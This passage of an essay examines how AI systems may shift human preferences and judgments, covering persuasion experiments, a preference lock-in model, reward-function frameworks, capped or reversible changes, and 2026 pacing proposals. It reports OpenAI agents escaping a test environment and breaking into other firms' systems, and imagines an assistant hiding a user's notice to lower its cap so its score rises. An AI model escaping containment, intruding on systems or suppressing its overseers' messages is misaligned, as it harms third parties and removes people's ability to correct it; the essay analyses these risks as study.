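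They then used software to measure the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made posts more negative, even after people had stopped remarking on them. An overseer who counted complaints would have concluded that people had accepted the heat, though they were as uncomfortable as before. The software measures mood crudely, and Twitter users are not typical of the population. Still, this is the clearest field evidence that an objection can disappear while its cause continues to do harm.

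### Do AI systems move people's views?

Unlike fish stocks or temperatures, an AI system can try to change what people think of it, and recent experiments have measured how persuasive such systems are. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate shift in opinion remained. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

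Hause Lin and colleagues, in a study also published in 2025, asked models to argue for political candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

These are single conversations, so what they imply for years of daily use depends on how the effect fades. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves her by 4 points, and 40% of the shift is left after a month. If each shift keeps fading at that rate, the total levels off at 4/(1 − 0.4), or about 7 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, each conversation adds 1.6 points and forty of them add 64. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish these cases. The effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted for at least two months, so at least some shifts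 do not fade quickly.

These experiments tested deliberate persuasion by models on subjects that most participants had heard of. Slow influence through everyday use is harder to measure. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant afterwards held opinions closer to the assistant's. It also cites work showing that help from a language model changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing. The paper's own contribution is a mathematical model of what happens if such influence continues for many rounds.

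### When a model and its users adapt to each other

Wei and colleagues start from Ferbach and colleagues' loop of picking and retraining, but they let people's preferences change along the way.

Each output x has a list of features φ(x), such as its topic or style, and a person's preferences are a list w with one weight for each feature. Her reward for an output, r(x), is the sum of each feature times its weight. She picks one of K outputs by the same rule as before, except that the reward is multiplied by τ, which measures how sharply she discriminates. Picks again make up a share η of the next round's training data, alongside a fixed reference. In each round the model's probabilities and the person's preferences change as follows:

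pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × H(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × wₜ + β × (average features of the new model's outputs)

H(x) is the factor by which picking changes how common an output x is. For large K, it is exp(τ r(x)) divided by the average of exp(τ r) over the model's outputs. Here β is the speed at which the person's preferences move towards what the model shows her, not the penalty per nat that β usually denotes.

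Suppose a model draws only cats and dogs, in equal numbers at first, and a user prefers cats to dogs by 0.1. Let K be large, τ = 1 and β = 0.1, with no reference data.

| Round | Share of cats if her preference is fixed | Share of cats if it adapts | Her adapting preference for cats over dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 62% | 62% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 73% | 79% | 0.26 |
| 15 | 82% | 96% | 0.48 |
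| 20 | 88% | 99.7% | 0.69 |

If she had started with a preference of 0.1 for dogs, the table would be the same with the animals swapped. A difference she might hardly notice at the start determines both what she sees and what she likes at the end.

Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that, without reference data, any output can be a resting point, where the model produces only that output and the person's preferences match it exactly. Her reward is then 1, the highest possible. She would report complete satisfaction in a survey whichever output had won, so her answers would not show whether a better one had lost.

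The proof that the loop reaches a given resting point applies only when the loop starts close to that point. If the outputs' features don't overlap, the winning output must already make up more than 87.5% of the total, and the preferences must already lie close to it. My cat example and the paper's own experiments start far outside that range and still lock in, so the effect occurs under much broader conditions than the theorem covers.

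Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has one resting point and reaches it from any start. Their proof requires picks to make up less than a sixth of the training data, even if people pick almost at random. The limit falls to about 0.3% at τ = 1 and to less than one part in ten billion at τ = 5, the value in their image experiments. They acknowledge that these bounds assume the worst case. With cats and dogs, τ = 1 and an evenly split reference, the actual limit is two thirds. The model returns to equal numbers from either start when picks are below that limit, but the outcome still depends on the start when they are above it. With picks at 90% of the data, the share of cats settles at about 91% or 9%.

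A single resting point doesn't mean that the user's judgment has prevailed. In the cat example, if 90% of the data comes from the reference, the model stays at about half cats and half dogs, and after twenty rounds the user's preference for cats has dropped from 0.1 to about 0.01. She has got used to the reference, so whoever chooses the reference data decides what she ends up wanting.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In each round the generator produced 10,000 pictures, a simulated user picked 5,000, and the researchers retrained the generator. With no reference data and a user who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. A user who initially preferred cats got mostly cats. When 90% of each batch came from real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal whichever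 preference the user began with. Wei and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles in four categories also support the theory.

The image experiments are weaker evidence about changing preferences than about the model. With β = 0.01, the simulated preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in twenty rounds. The generator locked in mainly because the user's taste was strong and nearly constant. In the runs with real photographs, the two users' preferences must still have been far apart at the end, even though the pictures were alike. No people took part, so β is a guess.

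Designers can use the reference to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and assigned these pictures a high collection cost. When half the data was an even mix of all classes, all four fell below 8%. A reference weighted towards the protected classes kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the data, and it cost about a third less than an even mix large enough to do the same. This works if someone has already decided what deserves protection, but people whose preferences follow the model may no longer be able to judge that.

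### Whose judgment should count?

If an AI system can change what people want, its designers have to choose which wants it should serve. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this choice in 2024 in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, a person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of the system's actions. They examine eight ways of scoring such a system and conclude that each either gives it a reason to influence people in ways those people would not want or makes it too cautious.

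A designer might have the system serve the person's judgment from before the change. The system then gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it also keeps serving her first wishes after she outgrows them. For example, a man who dislikes immigrants might ask his assistant, when he signs up, to leave their restaurants, books and events out of its suggestions. A year later he has made friends with an immigrant colleague and is ashamed of the request, but the system still filters its suggestions because it serves his original judgment.

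Scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment rewards the system for replacing wants that are hard to satisfy, though it seems more respectful. Suppose a reader likes long investigative reports, and a news app can satisfy her at 0.5 a day by showing them. If it pushes angry short clips instead, her satisfaction is 0.3 a day for ten days. By then she has acquired a taste for the clips, and her satisfaction stays at 0.9 a day. Over 100 days the clips total 84 and the reports 50, so the system scores higher by changing her taste, even though every daily score is accurate.

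The judgment after the change can be even worse. A man recruited by a sect may approve of everything that led him there, including the weeks when he wept and asked to go home. If we judge the whole period by his final view, those weeks count as good. Von Weizsäcker's ranking of states has the same weakness.

Some options avoid choosing between these times. A designer could ask what the person would have wanted if the system had never acted, as with the never-acted baseline for impact penalties. This fails for a lonely man who would have drifted into the sect on his own, because the system would then have to serve the sect member he would have become. A stricter rule would let the system act only when every version of the person prefers the result to inaction. Under that rule, an alcoholic who refuses treatment while drinking but would be grateful for it afterwards would never get it.

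### Value change as progress

Many people would still favour the later judgment, because changes in values have often been improvements. A system that had kept people's values as they were in 1800 would have defended slavery. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning itself leads people to consider the interests of wider and wider groups. On that view, distance from an old baseline can be a measure of success.

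People can also learn from exposure. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and found that people who have contact with members of another group are usually less prejudiced against it. Someone who gives up a prejudice after working alongside its targets has evidence that she lacked before. The shifting standards that Levari and colleagues measured may also have a good side, because people may start to object to lesser cruelties they used to overlook as violence grows rarer. Levari and colleagues mention that some people see such expansions as social awakening and others as political correctness, and they take no position.

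Any society that judges its past by its present values will find that it has improved, whichever way it changed. The winner in Wei and colleagues' model would pass the same test. To call a change progress, people need evidence that doesn't depend on their having been through it. For slavery, such evidence existed all along, since enslaved people condemned it without needing decades to get used to the idea that it was wrong. The woman's case is harder because the assistant has changed the person who might object at the end.

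### Three ways to tell them apart

Researchers could test whether the small steps changed people's judgments by also asking people who never took them. If a company gives an assistant to a random half of its applicants and makes the others wait, it can later ask both groups to judge a life in which the assistant makes 150 decisions a week. A gap between the groups shows that the small steps affected the answer, which is what Gino and Bazerman's design was meant to detect. If about half of each group approves, a study needs nearly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

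The people who waited are not necessarily right. They may object out of ignorance, as people might have objected to IVF before they knew any families who had used it. Researchers can partly test for this by giving them the facts and reasons users give for approving, then asking again. If the gap between the two groups closes, the users had probably learned something they could explain. If it stays, the users either got used to the change or know something that only experience teaches. Once everyone has the technology, nobody is left to ask, and later generations are no substitute, as the young fishers show.

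Presenting the steps in reverse order can test this without a group that never saw them. Half the participants read forty monthly descriptions that take the woman from making all her own decisions to making none of them, and the other half read the same descriptions backwards. Both groups then say which end is better. If each group prefers the end it arrived at, they have probably only got used to the change. People who have reached a judgment should give the same answer in either order.

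If people's judgments depend on order, that does not show which order leads to the sounder judgment. Agreement is not conclusive either, because both groups may share a prejudice they already had. Reading forty descriptions takes an hour, whereas the woman's tastes had more than three years to change, so an experiment could find no effect where real life would produce a large one. A company could test this on real users by handing decisions back to some of them month by month, but people who have lost a skill or a circle of friends do not return to where they began.

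The simplest comparison is to show people the start and the end side by side. Seeing the whole range seems to have helped people hold their standards in Levari's 2022 work. But people tend to favour whatever they believe is the current arrangement. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four classic scenarios testing this status quo bias in two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and found it in three of the scenarios, including choices about budgets and investments.

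To allow for this bias, researchers can tell half the participants that the first life is the present one and tell the rest that the second is. If participants' preferences follow the label, they aren't judging the lives themselves. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a related check called the reversal test. Someone who thinks that more of something would be bad is asked whether less would be good. If she rejects both, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be the best.

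A side-by-side comparison still leaves out what it is like to live either life, and the person comparing them has usually lived only one. Where human judgment is unsettled, the comparison may also produce no answer. Participants may split evenly between the two lives, or the same people may choose differently a month later. That result would at least distinguish a life that people have judged to be good from one that they have merely stopped questioning, which approval ratings do not.

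## What could keep the steps within settled ground?

People who discover that they have only got used to a change still need a way to stop or slow the next one. The simplest way is to limit the total distance from a fixed starting point as well as the size of each step.

### A total budget

Suppose the woman's assistant may still take over at most five more of her weekly decisions each month, but never more than 60 in total since she signed up. At five a month, it reaches 60 after a year and stops. The step limit keeps each change small enough to notice and undo, and the total limit stops the changes from adding up indefinitely. Adding fixed reference data to every round of training limits a model's drift in much the same way, as does capping how far its reference model may move.

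The designers can count the budget as distance from the start or as the total number of changes made. If they count distance, the assistant can hand back decisions about the dentist and take over those about holidays as often as she likes. If they count changes, an assistant that has used 40 changes taking over decisions has 20 left, enough for ten such swaps. After that it must leave everything as it is. Measuring distance requires a reliable record of her life on the first day, while counting changes requires only a running tally.

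The strongest objection to capping total change from the start is that the start may have been bad. In 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and today about one in 25 does. A cap on total change since 1800 might have stopped the fall in child mortality halfway, even though parents in 1800 needed no new moral judgment to welcome it. Distance from the start is only a rough proxy for distance from settled judgment, which covers even very large changes in some directions.

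A designer can reply by counting a change against the budget only if people have no settled view of it. Vaccines would then use none of the budget. But somebody has to sort the changes, which is hard because a change that is easy to judge can have consequences that people disagree about. Once most children survived, parents had fewer of them, and people argued for generations about contraception and women's work.

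One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Slate Star Codex post suggested a rule that doesn't use distance. The designers collect several rival theories of what people value, scale them so that they roughly agree about familiar cases, and choose the option whose lowest score across the theories is highest. In Steiner's example of ten models of someone's taste in food, one broken model was enough to give the strange meal the highest average score, but the cautious rule compares the lowest scores and selects the ordinary meal.

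A stricter version would allow a step only if none of the models scores it as a loss. As long as the models stay fixed, no number of these steps can add up to a loss on any of them. But one broken model that scores every change as a loss can block them all. The rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share, which is likely in unfamiliar cases if people built them all from the same familiar cases.

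### A list of allowed situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested another approach while discussing Demski's repeated quantilization. The AI system keeps a list of acceptable situations, which people lengthen over time, and returns to a safe default policy whenever it is outside them. If the list is too short, the system fails to finish some task, and people notice and can fix it. Shah doubts that anyone will find a method that works at every level of capability, so he would rather be able to see a method fail, repair it and carry on. He acknowledged that this won't work if the system behaves well only until nobody can correct it. The approach also needs a safe default, which is hard to find for a car on a highway.

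The list needs a rule for adding entries. Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause provided one for a simpler problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting of something, such as the electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, while trying to avoid any setting whose result falls below a safety threshold.

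1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Work out the highest and lowest plausible result for each setting from the measurements so far.
3. Add every setting that would still be above the threshold if the lowest plausible result were true at a safe setting nearby and results fell from there as steeply as they ever can.
4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the set.
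5. Try whichever of these is most uncertain, and return to step 2.

The original algorithm takes the plausible range from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried settings from tried ones. Simpler bounds are enough for the woman's assistant. Suppose she tries each arrangement for a month and rates her life from 0 to 10. Suppose also that her rating is always within 0.5 of her real view, that anything below 5 is unacceptable, and that handing over one more decision can lower her view by at most 0.05. With no decisions handed over, she rates her life at 7, so her real view is at least 6.5. Lowering it to 5 would take at least 1.5/0.05 = 30 decisions, so handing over up to 30 is safe. The algorithm then tries 30, the safe arrangement it knows least about.

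| Test | Decisions handed over | Her rating | Lowest plausible view | Allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0 to 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0 to 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 0 to 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0 to 82 |

The steps shrink as her rating nears the threshold. After the fourth test the algorithm learns little by going further, so it turns back to the untested settings between 0 and 30, where the best arrangement may lie. If life were also very good at 150 decisions but unacceptable at 100, the algorithm would never test 150, because it can't get there without passing through unacceptable settings.

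The guarantee depends on the figure of 0.05. If one decision, such as how to answer her sister's letters, could lower her view by 2, the algorithm might move directly to an unacceptable life. The guarantee therefore requires knowing in advance how much a single decision can lower her view, and nobody knows that in unsettled territory.

A more serious difficulty is that SafeOpt assumes the quantity it measures does not change. Suppose she gets used to each arrangement and rates every one at 7. Each test then adds 30 decisions to the allowed region, and after seven tests the region includes all 200. The algorithm has made no mistake, since she does report 7 each time.

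People can also turn against something they once accepted, as some Americans have with birth control, but the original algorithm never removes a setting from its safe set. Designers can make ratings count for less as they age. If her view can shift by 0.1 points a month, the lowest plausible view based on a year-old rating is 1.2 points lower than when she gave it. If all four tests are a year old, the allowed region shrinks to 0 to 6 and 20 to 40 until she is asked again. This helps with changes of mind that old ratings miss, but not with habituation, which distorts the new ratings, so the designers would also have to ask people who never took the steps.

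### Waiting until judgment has settled

Another rule is to wait until people's judgment of each step has settled before taking the next. The world would then move only into ground that the settled region already covers, so it could never cross that region's edge.

Researchers need at least three interviews to tell a change of mind from a temporary shift. If they held them six months apart, each step would take at least a year, and the assistant would need forty years to take over 200 decisions instead of the current forty months. Steps of 20 decisions would reduce this to ten years but put four times as much at stake in each.

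AI developers have begun to adopt waiting periods, though these last a set number of days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days and said the company might lengthen its own wait. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one and works at half speed without it, a 14-day wait adds seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 30 to 45. The actual delay would be shorter because older models can still help.

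Amodei wants to keep AI systems from speeding up their own improvement, and a fixed waiting period can help with that. But it can't show whether anyone has reached a judgment by day 14 or day 90. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme, developers would pause when tests revealed sufficiently dangerous capabilities, a principle that 93% of 51 experts had supported in an earlier survey. A rule for staying on settled ground would have to test people's judgments as well as the models.

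Some questions never settle. Americans are still divided over destroying the embryos left over from IVF, and a strict rule of waiting for agreement would have let the minority who object, or any other minority, block a step permanently. A defender of the rule can answer that it blocks only one path, since doctors could have offered IVF while fertilising only as many eggs as they meant to use, though fewer couples would then have had a child. Waiting also gives people time to get used to the last step, so the interviews would again have to include people who had not taken it.

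### Steps that people can take back

The self-torturer is trapped partly because his dial only turns up. If every step is reversible, people can go back after a mistake. But the woman won't ask to go back if each month looks like the last, so the designers also need to schedule a comparison with the start. The assistant might hand everything back for one month a year and then let her choose among the old arrangement, last year's and the present one. At most 60 new decisions could build up between comparisons.

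This works only if the old arrangement still exists. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored the older model for paying users within days. It could do so because it still had the model. People's skills are harder to keep. If the woman loses 2% of her ability to run her own affairs each month, she has less than half of it left after three years. A month of practice every year would slow the loss.

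The yearly month without the assistant is also a biased test. Someone who gives up a habit feels worst in the first weeks, so she may choose the assistant because stopping is unpleasant, even if she would be happier without it a year later. A longer break would be a fairer test, but few people would agree to one. She also can't undo changes in the world around her on her own. If restaurants start taking bookings only from assistants, living without one will be harder than it was before she had one.

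### Releasing AI systems gradually

AI developers have long argued that society can adapt if they release their systems in stages. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that this lets people and governments see what each system does, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are still low. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Arvind Narayanan adds that people who meet weak models first can strengthen their defences as the models improve. They lose that chance if the first model to spread widely is already very strong. Cotra doubts that defence will prevail even with staged release, because powerful AI systems with bad aims might work together against the people who rely on them.

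Gradual release is also open to the objection that its own baseline moves. Developers and users naturally compare each model with the last, so one that is only slightly more dangerous looks acceptable. Competition can move the baseline too. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy allowed the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

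OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

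Whether he is right depends on what moves the limit. The proposal amounts to

highest allowed capability = what people can do + an allowed gap

A fixed gap between AI and human capabilities is a real limit, because AI can then advance only as fast as people do. But if the gap grows with confidence, and confidence comes from the last release having gone well, each success loosens the limit. If the gap widens by a tenth after every successful release, and there are four releases a year, it will be 6.7 times as wide after five years of successes. The measure of human capabilities can also drift if it includes what people do with AI's help.

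OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The article also notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit would lie or who would verify it. A more promising part of the plan, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), is that the criteria for the first threshold should centre on whether models can still be monitored. That question means the same thing for the tenth model as for the first. But it is a question about control, and people can control a system without having a settled view of the world it is building.

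### Slowing the whole process

People might still be able to slow AI development even if no one can limit where it takes the world. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked for support for an international effort. Reece (2026) quotes a passage saying that society may need "the option to buy time".

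That month OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI model host Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman then said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work.

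Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown, though not a halt. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that a more capable swarm with aims like those of OpenAI's agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He estimated that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their models safer.

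Companies have since done more than governments. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, which also notes that the company kept announcing stronger models after the essay. Zvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at the companies still lack the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

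Governments have been less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence, which was to meet by November.

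In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for a law with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for the overall pace of AI development. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think his proposal is too weak, and two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban superintelligence.

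Measured against the speed at which people have settled earlier questions, the time on offer is short.

| Delay or change of view | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build others | 14 days |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks |
| The wait Amodei recommends | 60 to 90 days |
| Time Amodei hopes to gain by pacing | 1 to 2 years |
| From the first IVF birth to 77% approval in Australia | 3 years |
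| From Copenhagen's ventilators to a US model law on brain death | 29 years |

Two years might be enough for people to settle easy questions like IVF, but harder ones need much longer. Amodei asks for the time mainly so that researchers can make AI systems safe, which can happen much faster than public morals can change, though he also mentions public deliberation as a benefit. He had already compared political institutions, for their slowness, to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

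A pause also delays the crossing less than a lasting reduction in speed does. In the earlier race, halving the world's speed delayed the crossing from five years to twenty. If the world stops for two years and then resumes its old speed, it crosses after eight. By this arithmetic, Amodei's argument for pacing over pausing is stronger than his critics allow, provided the lower speed lasts.

A law that limits the risk of each step can still allow a large total risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a cap on risk, judged by independent assessors, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. This limits the risk in each month but not the total. A company that stayed just under 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, 45% over five years and 70% over ten. A limit of, say, 2% for the whole transition would cap the total, though assessors would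 have to estimate very small risks far more precisely than they can now.

### Who enforces the limits?

Every proposal so far assumes that people can still say no when a limit is reached. Jan Kulveit and colleagues dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to steer society. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each firm or ministry that replaces people may only be trying to keep up with its rivals. Losing influence in one area also makes problems in the others harder to correct. For example, a company that earns more from automation can spend more on influencing the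 laws that might limit it.

The woman's cap can fail if the assistant gains control over the messages she needs to adjust it. Suppose she can lower the cap by replying to a monthly notice, and around the twentieth month the assistant takes over her email and starts choosing which messages she sees. Its proxy is the share of its choices that she leaves unchanged, and people who read such notices tend to change things, so the assistant scores higher if the notice goes to junk. The cap then formally remains in force, but she has lost her means of lowering it.

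One obvious safeguard is to reserve some decisions for people permanently, including all decisions about the limits. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though no written statement recorded the agreement. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. People who approve every recommendation are making the decisions only formally.

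A licence to run or extend a system could instead lapse every year unless people actively renewed it, so the process would stop if they neglected it. This protects less against dependence, because switching off a system becomes more expensive as people rely on it more. If the cost were 1% of national income in the first year and doubled annually, it would be 16% after four years, and governments would renew almost any licence.

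Others doubt that losing work means losing power. Pensioners and children produce little, yet democracies spend heavily on both. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that depend on workers, most of whom expect to grow old. Nobody knows how a state would treat its citizens if it needed almost none of them. A more hopeful reply is that AI systems could defend people's interests if they faithfully served their users, since each voter would have an able adviser. But OpenAI itself warns that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond control if it is far beyond human understanding, which counts against relying on this. The advisers might also change what their users want.

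Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, so that people can see it shrink, and limiting how much of it passes to AI systems. A fixed minimum of human control would be a total budget on which every other limit depends. People would have to set this minimum while they could still enforce it, and so before they knew much about what they would give up by keeping it.
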